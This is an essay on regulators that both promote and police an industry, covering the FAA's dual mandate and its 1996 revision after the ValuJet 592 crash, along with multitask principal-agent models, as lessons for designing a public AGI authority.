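# Agencies That Both Promote and Police a Technology, and What They Imply for an AGI Authority

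## What a conflicting mandate is

A *combined mandate* is a legal duty on one body to pursue two aims that can conflict. Some public bodies must by law both help an industry grow and protect the public from the harm it can do. Others run two government policies that can conflict, and a few build or operate a technology while also writing its safety rules. Legislatures have created many combined mandates, often for sensible reasons, and tend to reconsider them after a disaster.

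On 2 October 1996, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon gave an example of a conflicting mandate while the US Senate was debating a bill on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates civil flying (Congressional Record, 1996). In his example, an FAA official believes that new equipment, such as better flight data recorders, would greatly improve safety, but the equipment is very expensive. The law at the time gave the FAA both a safety mandate, a duty to protect the public from harm, and a promotional mandate, a duty to foster the industry's growth. The official therefore had to decide whether the gain in safety outweighed the cost to the aviation community, and Wyden did not think an air safety official should make that judgment. The bill became law that month and removed the language on promotion.

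The official in Wyden's example was hypothetical, and Wyden named no safety measure that the FAA had dropped to spare the airlines. The example shows how a conflict could arise but not that it had done damage.

### Three forms

An agency has a conflicting mandate when more effort on one duty makes another harder to fulfil. Having several goals cannot itself be the problem, because every agency does. Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, makes this point at length in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). Congress requires all US federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions, limit paperwork, open their files to the public and spare small businesses where they can, whatever else their founding statutes demand. Conflicting mandates take three main forms, which differ in the job the agency does besides regulating.

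The FAA before 1996 was a *promoter and regulator*. As FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the agency to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety, and to encourage civil aeronautics in general. Private firms built and flew the aircraft, and the agency had to encourage more flying while restraining those firms. Some oil and gas agencies are in a similar position, except that they act as landlords. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulatory bodies, gives the examples of the Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Board and the US Bureau of Land Management, which lease public property to companies for exploration and then regulate the production that follows.

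A body can also run *two public policies* without having an industry to promote. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets monetary policy and examines banks, but it has no duty to make banking grow. A decision that suits one policy may still harm the other. For example, a rise in interest rates that curbs inflation may weaken the banks that the Fed's examiners are trying to keep sound. The conflict was more direct at the former US Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had to find and remove people who were in the country illegally and also ease the entry of foreign farm workers. Carrigan and Poole cite research that traced low morale among its staff to this conflict.

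The remaining form is the *builder-regulator*, a body that develops or operates a technology and also sets or enforces its safety rules. Clean examples are scarce. The nearest one in Biber's article is the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests for timber, among other uses, and must protect the soil, water and wildlife on the same land. Biber makes the agency's history his main case study because observers have long accused it of putting timber first. Carrigan and Poole describe how that priority became established. The service hired people who fitted it, trained them in a way that removed nonconformists, and rotated rangers between posts so that none grew too attached to a local community. As a result, rangers scattered across a huge territory made fairly consistent decisions, which tended to favour timber.

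The Forest Service is only loosely comparable to an agency overseeing a technology, since foresters do not invent forests and a badly managed stand of trees threatens far fewer people than a badly designed reactor. But the people who enforce its limits are judging their own organisation's programme, which is the feature that matters most here. When the FAA inspects an airline, each keeps its own records, and Congress or a newspaper can compare them. The airline can complain that the agency is too strict, and passengers can complain that it is too lax. A builder-regulator has no such counterpart. The applicant and the judge share a budget, a chief and a reputation, so any finding of danger counts against the agency's own work.

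This last form comes closest to an *AGI authority*, a proposed public body with power over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. An authority that only licensed private developers would resemble the FAA, while one that also built the systems would be a builder-regulator.

### Delegation and independence

Legislatures rarely make such decisions case by case. They delegate by passing a law that gives an agency a task and the power to carry it out. Biber uses economists' terms for this. The party that hands over the task, here mainly Congress, is the principal, and the party that performs it is the agent. A principal delegates because it lacks the time, expertise or staff to do the work itself. Delegation creates two lasting problems. The agent may want different things than the principal does, and finding out what the agent is doing takes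 money and effort.

An *independent agency* is a public body whose decisions the law shields from day-to-day direction by elected politicians. Carrigan and Poole list the usual devices: leaders who can be removed only for good cause, a board instead of a single head, fixed terms for board members, a required balance of parties among them, and funding from fees instead of an annual budget vote. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, had most of these. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), its five commissioners came from both parties and served seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

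Such provisions do not guarantee independence in practice. A board with every protection against the president still depends on the legislature for money unless it has its own income. Carrigan and Poole review research finding that, in developing countries, how often governments replace the head of the central bank is a better guide to its independence than anything in the statute. They conclude that independence is a matter of degree.

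The legal basis for agency independence in the United States changed in the summer of 2026. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of the listed causes. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision explicitly overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners. The same day a different majority, five to four, kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump may fire heads of independent agencies, but not the Federal Reserve* (2026). Lawyers at Jones Day (2026) note that this exception rests on the historical tradition of independent monetary policy,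 and that the rulings leave open how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors are protected. That question could easily come up over bank supervision, which looks much more like law enforcement than setting interest rates does. The general arguments about independence still apply, but a new American regulator with enforcement powers would probably have leaders whom the president could dismiss at will.

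One reason politicians give up control is the *credible commitment problem*, which is their difficulty in keeping to a long-run policy when short-run gains tempt them to abandon it. Low interest rates before an election bring jobs now and inflation later, so a government's promise of low inflation is hard to believe until it gives up control of interest rates. Similarly, a telecommunications company has to invest heavily in a network before it earns anything, and it will hesitate if it expects ministers to change the rules afterwards. Carrigan and Poole cite studies in which regulated firms invested more where the regulator was independent. The large body of evidence on central banks is less clear than its reputation suggests. Most studies associate independence with lower inflation, but one study of rich countries found that low inflation often came first, which suggests that a public already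 averse to inflation may be producing both.

Expertise is another reason for making an agency independent. Officials have more reason to analyse issues carefully if politicians cannot easily discard their work, and a specialised body learns things that a legislature never will. The motive can also be political, since a government that expects to lose the next election may make an agency independent to protect its policies from its successors.

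Independence makes an agency less accountable. Voters cannot dismiss its board, and elected politicians have given up much of their control over it. A combined mandate makes this worse, because if the legislature sets two conflicting aims without ranking them, unelected officials decide how much safety to give up for how much growth.

### Capture and ordinary cost

A conflicting mandate is different from *regulatory capture*, which is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees, though the two can occur together and people often confuse them. Capture concerns whose interests officials serve, while a conflict in the mandate comes from the statute and affects officials whether or not they have contact with lobbyists. Biber's central claim is that an agency with conflicting goals will neglect some of them even when it has not fallen under the industry's influence and its staff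 are not slacking. An agency that wants exactly what Congress wants can still go wrong, because Congress cannot be sure that their goals match and so has to reward the results it can see.

The distinction between capture and a conflicting mandate matters when choosing a remedy. A legislature might respond to capture by restricting the movement of staff between agency and industry or by changing the agency's funding, but neither step removes a statutory duty to promote. Independence can protect an agency from politicians whom the industry has captured, but it may also leave the agency to face the firms it regulates alone. Carrigan and Poole also warn against diagnosing capture too quickly. They found little systematic evidence for the common claim that industry fees make regulators lenient, and they note that cases commentators denounce as capture are often more complicated. A promotional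 mandate makes capture harder to identify, because an agency that favours industry for bad reasons can point to its legal duty.

Ordinary trade-offs between cost and safety are harder to distinguish from a combined mandate, and Wyden's example blurs the two. The flight recorder would cost just as much if the statute said nothing about promotion. A regulator responsible only for safety would still have to ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere, or whether a rule would be too expensive for airlines to comply with. Carrigan and Poole point out that a regulator that must weigh benefits against costs can describe its job as one goal, making efficient rules, or as two. A promotional mandate adds the health of the industry as a goal, so cost is no longer only a limit on how the agency pursues safety. The agency's leaders can take credit for the industry's health, and a congressional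 committee can criticize them over it. That difference is real, but an outsider might never be able to tell which kind of reasoning decided a single case such as the recorder.

Some agencies are borderline cases. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must make sure that new drugs are safe and effective, and it must also review them promptly. These duties conflict, but both exist to benefit patients, so the agency's mandate is closer to a single difficult goal than to a combination of promotion and policing.

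### Two meanings of "dual mandate"

In aviation, "dual mandate" means a mandate both to promote the industry and to keep it safe, and speakers generally use the term as a complaint. Wyden used it to describe the FAA's role, and *Public Law 104-264*, the act that came out of the 1996 debate, has a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate." Another speaker in the Congressional Record that month used the phrase "dual and dueling missions."

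Economists use "dual mandate" for something else, the Federal Reserve's duty to pursue stable prices and high employment. These goals can also conflict, since raising interest rates to slow inflation may reduce employment, and in the broad sense they form a combined mandate. But both are goals of monetary policy, and the Fed pursues them largely through the same decision about interest rates. It would keep both goals even if Congress moved all bank examination to another agency. The debate over whether Congress should do that is about a different pair of duties, monetary policy and bank supervision.

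### Three remedies

Legislatures that dislike a combined mandate have mostly chosen among three responses. The first is to *reword the mandate* by deleting one aim or ranking it below the other, as Congress did for the FAA. This is quick and leaves the organisation, its staff and its habits intact. Ranking the aims also settles less than it seems to. Biber gives the example of the National Park Service, which must provide for visitors' enjoyment only in ways that leave the parks unimpaired. Conservation plainly comes first, but the service still has to decide how much building for tourists is too much.

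They can also *split the agency* and put the conflicting functions in different bodies, which scholars call structural separation. According to Carrigan and Poole, this was the consensus recommendation after both the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Japanese nuclear disaster. Each new body has one purpose that its staff can understand, and politicians can see more easily what each is doing. But coordination suffers, because separate agencies share less information and fight over territory. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that giving competing missions to one organisation can be better than separating them when the tasks depend on each other.

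The third response is to *keep the agency whole with internal walls*, also called internal separation. Both functions stay in one agency but have their own staff, decision-makers or reporting lines. Managers can reinforce the walls by placing the groups in different cities, recruiting them from different professions or running them on incompatible computer systems, though the last sometimes happens by accident. Keeping promoters away from inspectors also blocks the exchange of information that was the reason for putting them in one agency, and somebody at the top is still responsible for both.

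Biber discusses other options, such as Congress taking back difficult decisions or a second agency having the power to block the first one's choices. These take more of the legislature's time or produce more litigation.

All of these remedies assume that the two functions can be told apart. That is less certain for an agency that regulates what it builds, since the engineers who understand a system well enough to judge it may be the ones who made it. An earlier question is whether a legislature should create such an agency at all. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has argued that an unelected body may be given power only to pursue one clear goal, or several ranked in strict order. Would a public authority that both develops and regulates AGI break that rule?

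## How a second goal changes a regulator's decisions

Tucker's rule is worth arguing about only if a second goal changes what an agency does. Economists and lawyers have a fairly precise account of why officials with two duties often fail to balance them well, even when everyone acts in good faith.

### What overseers can see

An agency that promotes an industry can report results every quarter, such as licences issued, revenue collected and passengers carried. The benefits of its safety work are harder to count, because nobody can identify the crash that an inspector prevented, and a year without a crash may reflect good inspection or good luck.

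A legislator can hardly tell from a decade without a major crash whether an agency inspects carefully. Suppose careful inspection cuts the yearly chance of a major crash from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. A careless agency will still get through ten years without one about 66 per cent of the time, and a careful agency about 82 per cent of the time. Major crashes are very visible, but they are rare and often happen after the officials whose decisions allowed them have moved on.

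Overseers can reward an agency only for work they see. According to Biber, Congress can summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, change the agency's budget, or widen or narrow its jurisdiction, and the president can block its proposals or remove political appointees. These tools are less precise than a private firm's bonuses, and each takes the overseer's time. If a committee asks about the licensing backlog every year but about safety only after a disaster, managers will put their best people on the backlog. Inspectors who hope for promotion will notice that licensing offers better careers. Safety then loses staff and attention, even though nobody has decided that it matters less.

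This argument could fail if overseers found a way to observe safety work directly, or if work on licences took nothing away from work on safety. A formal model makes it easier to see how much the argument depends on each assumption.

### The multitask model

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). Its opening example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure, and to drill the basic skills that were tested. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils answers to the state's basic skills test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

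In the model, a principal (here the legislature) hires an agent (here an official) to do several tasks. The principal cannot observe the agent's effort. It sees only a score for each task, which equals the effort plus a random error, and it pays a fixed sum plus a certain amount for each point scored. The agent dislikes risk, and each further unit of effort costs the agent more than the last. When the agent does some of every task, the best reward rates for the principal to set are

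a = (I + rCS)⁻¹B

The symbols mean the following:

- **a** is the list of reward rates, one for each task. A rate is what the agent gains from one more point on that score.
- **B** lists what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal.
- **r** is the agent's aversion to risk. At zero, the agent does not mind if pay depends on luck.
- **C** is a table of effort costs. Its diagonal entries give the speed at which further effort on a task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. Its other entries give the amount by which work on one task makes further work on the other more costly.
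- **S** is a table of measurement noise. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the errors in the scores, and its other entries are zero when the errors are unrelated.
- **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.

Without noise or risk aversion, the formula reduces to a = B, so the principal pays the agent exactly what the work is worth. Noise lowers the rates because it makes the agent's income risky, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. Since C multiplies S, noise in measuring one task also affects the best rate for the other.

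In this example with invented numbers, an official has two tasks, promotion and safety. The public values both equally, so B = (1, 1). The official's risk aversion r is 1. The cost table C is [[1, 0.3], [0.3, 1]], so work on either task makes the other somewhat more tiring. The noise variance is 0.5 for promotion and 4 for safety.

Multiplying C by S and adding I gives [[1.5, 1.2], [0.15, 5]], whose determinant is 7.32. The reward rate is (5 − 1.2)/7.32, or about 0.52, for promotion and (1.5 − 0.15)/7.32, or about 0.18, for safety. The official works on each task until the burden of a little more effort equals the reward for it. The resulting effort is about 0.51 on promotion and 0.03 on safety, a ratio of roughly sixteen to one, although the public cares equally about both.

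If the legislature instead hires one official for each task, the best rate for safety becomes 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The safety official's effort is also 0.20, more than six times as much as before. Promotion effort rises too, to 0.67.

The official with both jobs puts less effort into safety because promotion has already tired them. The reward for safety is nearly the same in the two arrangements, 0.18 for this official and 0.20 for a safety specialist, so it cannot explain the gap. About 0.15 of the 0.18 only offsets the extra burden from promotion, and the rest motivates safety work. The legislature in the example has already cut the reward for promotion from 0.67 to 0.52 to protect safety. If it offered one official the rates that suit two specialists, 0.67 and 0.20, the official would do no safety work.

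### Which assumptions matter

Changing one number at a time shows where the result comes from.

| Arrangement | Reward for promotion | Reward for safety | Promotion effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official, original numbers | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| One official for each task | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| One official, safety as easy to measure as promotion | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
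| One official, each task makes the other easier (−0.3 in place of 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.53 |

The official favors promotion over safety largely because the legislature can measure promotion better. If it could measure both equally well, the official would divide effort evenly. The interaction between the tasks matters just as much. If the figure of 0.3 rose to 0.375, safety effort would fall to zero. If it became negative, so that doing one task made the other easier, an official with both tasks would do more safety work than a specialist, 0.53 against 0.20.

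This version of the argument also requires risk aversion. A risk-neutral official would accept rates of 1 for both tasks and put equal effort into each, however noisy the scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the general argument does not depend on risk aversion, because similar distortions arise when a risk-neutral agent can manipulate the score.

The example makes separation look better than it should in two ways. It compares one official with two, so part of the gain is simply extra staff. It also models jobs, not agencies. A chief who gave the two tasks to different people in the same agency, and judged each by the right score, would get the same 0.20, so the numbers support internal separation as much as structural separation. Justifying two agencies requires a further assumption that the rewards that matter, such as budgets and the leadership's standing, go to the agency as a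 whole, so that the chief feels the same pull as the single official and passes it on to staff.

The example also assumes that officials do safety work only for a reward, which is unfair to most inspectors. Elsewhere in the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people like working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. They then consider a building contractor whose work has one quality the customer can measure, such as finishing on time, and another that is essential but cannot be measured. The best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to the deadline. This suggests that overseers who cannot measure safety should stop rewarding officials for issuing licences, whether or not they split the agency. An official on a flat salary gains nothing by favouring either task, and so can divide the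 day as the law requires. But legislatures care about jobs and growth, so they would find it hard to stop rewarding licences.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal who divides many small tasks between two identical agents should make only one agent responsible for each task. The tasks that are hard to measure should all go to the same agent, who should have weaker incentives and a lighter workload. In government, that would mean a safety body with no targets for speed. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely tasks can be sorted this way, since a factory cannot always separate the quantity of output from its quality. Licensing has the same problem. Issuing a reactor licence includes judging the reactor safe, so Congress cannot give the two tasks to different bodies.

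The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Electronics firms tended to use their own salaried sales staff instead of outside agents where they had trouble measuring an individual's sales. This fits the model, but selling electronics is very different from inspecting aircraft. Biber adds that other researchers have used limited data to challenge some of the model's predictions, though not the ones about neglected tasks.

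### Careers and unclear missions

Few civil servants are paid according to their output. They work hard partly because good results build a reputation, which leads to promotion or a better job elsewhere. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modeled government officials with this motive and found that having several missions weakens it. The effect is greater when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which one the agency is pursuing.

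If an agency has one known aim and achieves it, observers can credit its staff with talent. But if it has two aims and nobody knows how it ranks them, a year with few licences might reflect incompetence or admirable caution. Observers therefore learn little about the staff's ability from the results, and the staff have less reason to work hard. Specialised officials have stronger incentives, and a shared profession can give an agency a sense of mission that its statute does not supply.

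In the model of Dewatripont and colleagues, agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. A legislature that wants an independent regulator therefore has a reason, apart from safety, to give it a single task. The model explains why politicians would closely control an agency with several missions. Whether they should is a question about democratic authority as well as incentives.

### Why neglect persists

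Biber accepts that agencies have some incentive to fix this problem themselves, but explains why they often fail to. If an agency neglects safety because safety is poorly measured, it could develop better measures and get credit from its overseers for what it achieves.

Some goals are hard to measure, because endangered animals hide, for example, or because people disagree about what makes a landscape beautiful. Others could be measured, but at a price nobody will pay. One researcher estimated in the mid-1980s that tracking the yearly population of a single major bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Agencies may also have internal reasons to keep a narrow focus. They often pay less than private employers, so they use a mission to attract staff, and a clear mission makes those staff easier to judge. An agency that acquires a new goal later has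 already hired people for the old one. Biber cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's account of the FBI, which for years concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug distribution and other organised crime. The robberies were easier to investigate and prosecute, and carried less risk of corrupting the agents.

Biber's history of the Forest Service shows how long such neglect can last. Congress added wildlife and recreation to the service's explicit goals in 1960 and told it in 1976 to maintain the diversity of plants and animals, but logging in the national forests rose through the late 1970s and 1980s. Some of the service's planning software required a minimum amount of timber regardless of the effect on anything else. In the 1970s, biologists began to warn that logging old forests in the Pacific Northwest was harming the spotted owl, but the service was slow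 to collect data on the bird. Steven Yaffee, a historian of the dispute, wrote that its officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more", because the facts could only hinder logging. Congress's audit office reported in 1991 that the service and another land agency regularly failed to carry out the wildlife monitoring promised in their own plans.

The case fits the theory well, but other causes were also at work. Biber himself thinks the outcome had more causes than it needed, including pressure for timber from the White House and from the committees that set the budget. Those committees rewarded timber both because they wanted it and because they could measure it, and the effects of these two motives are hard to separate. In a survey the service published in 1994, employees said that the agency should put wildlife and recreation first, but that it actually put timber first. By then,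 at least, the staff's own preferences could not explain the priority given to timber.

### Rival advocates

The owl case shows a problem that the multitask model leaves out. An agency gathers the facts on which others judge its decisions, and it has little reason to look for facts that count against its own programme. *Advocates*, a 1999 paper by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gives a formal argument for dividing the search for facts among separate parties.

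In an example with invented numbers, an official can search for reasons to tighten a safety rule and for reasons to relax it. Each search takes one unit of effort and has a 40% chance of success. The rule changes only if exactly one search succeeds, because reasons on both sides cancel out. The overseer can see only what happens to the rule, and pays the official a bonus when it changes.

Suppose an official can search for evidence for tightening a rule and for evidence for loosening it, and gets a bonus if the rule changes either way. Each search takes one unit of effort and has a 40 per cent chance of success. One search gives the official a 40 per cent chance of the bonus, but doing both raises the chance only to 48 per cent, because the findings cancel if both searches succeed. The bonus would have to be worth at least 12.5 units to justify the second search. If two officials do one search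 each, and one is paid when the rule is tightened and the other when it is loosened, each official's search raises their chance of a bonus from zero to 24 per cent, so a bonus of about 4.2 units is enough. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would justify one official doing both.

Courts also rely on opposing advocates, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The main drawback is that advocates conceal whatever hurts their side, so the method works only if each can find what the other hides and someone with authority over both can follow the evidence. A promotional agency and a safety agency can be good advocates, but neither is then a neutral judge. The contest is also unfair if the promoter has ten times the staff.

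Rivalry is sometimes possible without splitting an agency. Biber, drawing on the law professors J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, describes a milder arrangement in which one agency lobbies another by commenting on its decisions. The comments have little or no legal force, but they can bring out information that the deciding agency did not want to collect and embarrass it into measuring the goal it has neglected.

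### The case for one agency

Defenders of combined agencies argue that the data that help an industry improve a design are often the same data that reveal its dangers, so one agency can use them for both purposes. Carrigan and Poole add that combining missions also reduces duplicated administration, though it can lower staff motivation.

Lee's *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016) makes a broader legal argument against limiting every agency to one narrow purpose. Lee concedes that an agency can more easily motivate staff, build expertise and balance its aims when those aims agree. But Congress has to run the whole government, and agencies that split functions must negotiate with one another and may duplicate work. An agency that concentrates on its core mission may also ignore its other legal duties, and Lee argues that the resulting gaps can lead to a crisis. A combined agency can limit the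 conflict between its aims by, for example, setting deadlines, using visible measures for the weaker goal and giving the unit that pursues it some autonomy.

The multitask model supports the defenders when work on one task helps with the other. In the last row of the table, one official does more of every task, which is consistent with the finding in *Clarity or collaboration*.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the interaction that matters is whether doing one task makes the other easier for the official, not whether the two results are worth more to the public together. Defenders of promotional mandates often argue that safety is good for business, since nobody will fly with an airline that crashes. That is true, but it only shows that promotion and safety share benefits. Passengers may well fly more because inspections are good, yet an hour that an inspector spends on a trade delegation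 is still an hour not spent inspecting planes. So it matters whether an argument for combining the two tasks shows that they share work or only that they share benefits.

A regulator can err by approving something dangerous or by refusing something that would have done more good than harm. Suppose that a new type of aircraft would bring benefits worth $10 million, and that a disaster would do $1 billion of harm. Approval is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. An agency that bears the full blame for disasters but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefits will approve the aircraft only if that chance is below 0.1 per cent. It will refuse an aircraft with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, even though the expected harm, $5 million, is half the benefit. A safety-only agency might behave like this because it gets no credit for the flights it makes possible, and the benefits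 lost when it keeps a useful product off the market go unseen.

An agency responsible for both mistakes would draw the line in the right place if its overseers noticed both in proportion. If they noticed all of the benefits but only half of the harm, because disasters are rare and come late, the agency would accept a risk of up to 2 per cent. The argument for combining the two roles therefore depends on balanced attention from overseers, which opponents of combining say is missing.

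The fear of over-restriction follows from the same logic as the fear of neglect, with the tasks reversed, but that logic doesn't show how often over-restriction happens. Complaints from industry are one limit on it. A firm that cannot get its licence will complain to the agency, the newspapers and Congress, so even a safety-only regulator hears a lot about the benefits it is blocking. The people who would have gained from the product seldom know it was on offer, so they complain much less. The over-restriction argument is therefore strongest for new products without an established industry behind them.

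### When each arrangement does better

Splitting promotion and safety between two agencies works better when the two jobs compete for the same hours and budget, when overseers can see much more of one than of the other, and when few of the staff need to know both. A single agency works better when the same investigation serves both purposes and a second agency would have to repeat it. The case for a single agency also gets stronger as safety becomes easier to observe, for instance where minor incidents are frequent enough for inspectors to count and compare, so overseers don't have to wait for a disaster to judge safety.

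The effect of a promotional goal depends heavily on what the statute means by "promotion". It can mean advocacy, such as trade fairs, export campaigns and speeches about the industry's future. Advocacy diverts time and loyalty from safety and contributes almost nothing to it, so a legislature can move it to another department with little loss. Promotion can also mean considering an activity's benefits when setting its limits. A legislature cannot move that task elsewhere, because a regulator responsible only for safety would still have to make the same judgement, as it would with Wyden's flight recorder.

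Splitting an agency changes who settles the conflict between its aims but doesn't remove the conflict. Inside one agency, the chief decides how much risk to accept, perhaps in private. When two agencies disagree, the dispute goes to a minister, a legislature or a court. That takes longer, but outsiders can see the choice and know whom to blame for it. The delay does the most harm when decisions are urgent and frequent, and the openness is most valuable when a mistake would be large and hard to reverse.

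Theory cannot show which of these effects is larger in practice, but Christopher Carrigan has tried to measure the net result by comparing the performance scores of US agencies. The simplest reform changes only the wording of an agency's mandate. In the model, this helps only if it changes what overseers reward or how officials divide their time.

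## Rewording the mandate: the FAA after ValuJet

Congress gave the FAA its promotional duties when it created the agency in August 1958, but it acted because the country needed one body to control all flying. Two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other that year had shown this need (Gelder 1959, *Air Law*). President Eisenhower asked for an independent agency on 13 June.

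The promotional language of the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* is in two sections. Section 103 lists matters that the agency's Administrator had to "consider" as being in the public interest, including the regulation of air commerce "in such manner as to best promote its development and safety" and the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". Section 305 "empowered and directed" the Administrator to encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce. Congress treated the two sections differently when it amended the law in 1996.

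The Act also made the FAA more than a regulator. The agency ran air traffic control, could develop and test improved aircraft, and could delegate some of its powers to private persons. Congress gave accident investigation to a separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done that work since 1967. It can criticise the FAA and recommend new rules but cannot order the FAA to adopt them.

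### ValuJet 592

On 11 May 1996 a DC-9 belonging to ValuJet, a young low-fare airline, crashed into the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami for Atlanta, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) traced the crash to a cargo hold fire started by chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks through a reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had handed the generators to ValuJet as cargo without packing or identifying them properly.

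The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech had mishandled the generators, ValuJet had not supervised its contractor, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. The board added that the FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's heavy maintenance or responded to earlier fires involving oxygen generators. The Los Angeles Times (1997) called the criticism of the FAA the harshest in the report. The board staff's first draft had listed only the FAA's and SabreTech's shortcomings as probable causes and had given ValuJet's less weight.

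On 14 February 1996, three months before the crash, an FAA maintenance office suggested in a report that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet. The airline kept flying until June, when it agreed to stop after a special inspection.

The hold that caught fire was a "class D" compartment, which designers made small and nearly airtight so that a fire would use up the oxygen and go out. But some cargo supplies its own oxygen. In 1988, after a chemical fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet, the NTSB recommended detectors and extinguishers for all such compartments. The FAA studied the proposal and dropped it in 1993. It doubted that the equipment would protect passengers much, and it reportedly put the cost to airlines at about $350 million. The NTSB later concluded that flight 592 would likely not have crashed if the FAA had followed the 1988 advice. The board acknowledged that the fire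 might have been too intense for a suppression system to put out, but thought that the system would have slowed it and that an early warning would likely have given the crew time to land.

This was a real case of the choice between costly equipment and safety that Wyden would describe to the Senate that October, but it is less damning than it looks. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, then valued a prevented death at about $2.5 million, so $350 million of equipment was worth buying if it would save 140 lives over its service. Flight 592 alone killed 110 people. The costs and benefits were therefore close, and the right decision depended on how likely a serious hold fire was. The FAA trusted the airtight design and thought such a fire unlikely, despite the earlier generator fires. A regulator with no duty to promote aviation could have made the same mistake.

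A promotional duty could still have influenced the decision by leading officials to consider the cost to airlines rather than to passengers. Richard Kessler, an Atlanta lawyer whose wife died on flight 592, told a Senate committee he had heard that smoke detectors would cost a penny or two per ticket. Senator Ted Stevens put Kessler's statement into the *Congressional Record* of the October debate. Kessler's figure left out extinguishers, but even the full $350 million, spread over ten years and some 600 million passengers a year, comes to about six cents a ticket. An official focused on protecting airlines would be more likely to see the cost as large than one focused on passengers. Nobody has shown how officials saw it in 1993.

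The crash prompted the FAA to act after the recommendation had failed to. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, new rules then required fire detection and suppression in existing and future cargo compartments. The agency issued the rules in 1998 and gave airlines three years to comply.

Federico Peña, the Secretary of Transportation, vouched for ValuJet's safety in the days after the accident, which made him look like the airline's spokesman. By June he was asking Congress to re-examine the FAA's mandate. According to FLYING, critics were accusing the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and some legal scholars were arguing that nobody could both protect passengers and promote the industry.

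### Section 401, word by word

Congress responded in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which President Clinton signed on 9 October, five months after the crash. Section 401, titled "Elimination of dual mandate", consists of a few lines of insertions and deletions. The table compares the old and new text.

| Part of the law | Before October 1996 | After |
|---|---|---|
| List of matters to consider, new first item | (nothing) | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
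| Same list, on regulation | regulating air commerce in a way that best promotes "its development and safety" | regulating air commerce in a way that best promotes "safety" |
| Same list, on the industry | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
| Order to the Administrator | encourage the development of "civil aeronautics and air commerce" | encourage the development of "civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

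The new first item is the most important because it put safety and security above everything else on a list that had no order of importance before 1996. But the list is still one of things to consider. Congress did not say how much development the Administrator may give up for a small gain in safety, and nobody has read the new item as forbidding every trade-off, since that would ground every aircraft.

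Striking "its development and" was also a real change. "Air commerce" roughly means the business of flying, and after 1996 neither passage told the FAA to develop it. The change to the third item looks minor. Congress replaced "promoting, encouraging," with "encouraging", so the FAA was no longer told to promote civil aeronautics but was still told to encourage and develop it. The same amendment added new aviation technology to what the agency should encourage.

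The Administrator kept the duty, derived from section 305 of the 1958 Act, to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Congress set out to remove the word "promotion", but the amended section is still called "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce".

That result was a compromise. The House and Senate had passed different bills, so a conference committee with members from both wrote the final text. The committee's report, the House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), describes both versions. The House had voted to strike the promotional language from the list and from the order. The Senate had left the development of civil aeronautics in the order and added safety beside it. The conferees took the House's changes to the list and the Senate's change to the order. The compromise therefore removed the most promotional language from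 the list, which is less binding than the order, but left the FAA with a duty in the order to promote aviation.

### What Congress thought it had done

The conferees said they wanted to make clear that the FAA's highest priority was safety and security. They meant the provision to address "any public perceptions that might exist" that promoting air commerce could conflict with regulating safety. They did not intend it to require any change in the agency's organisation or functions.

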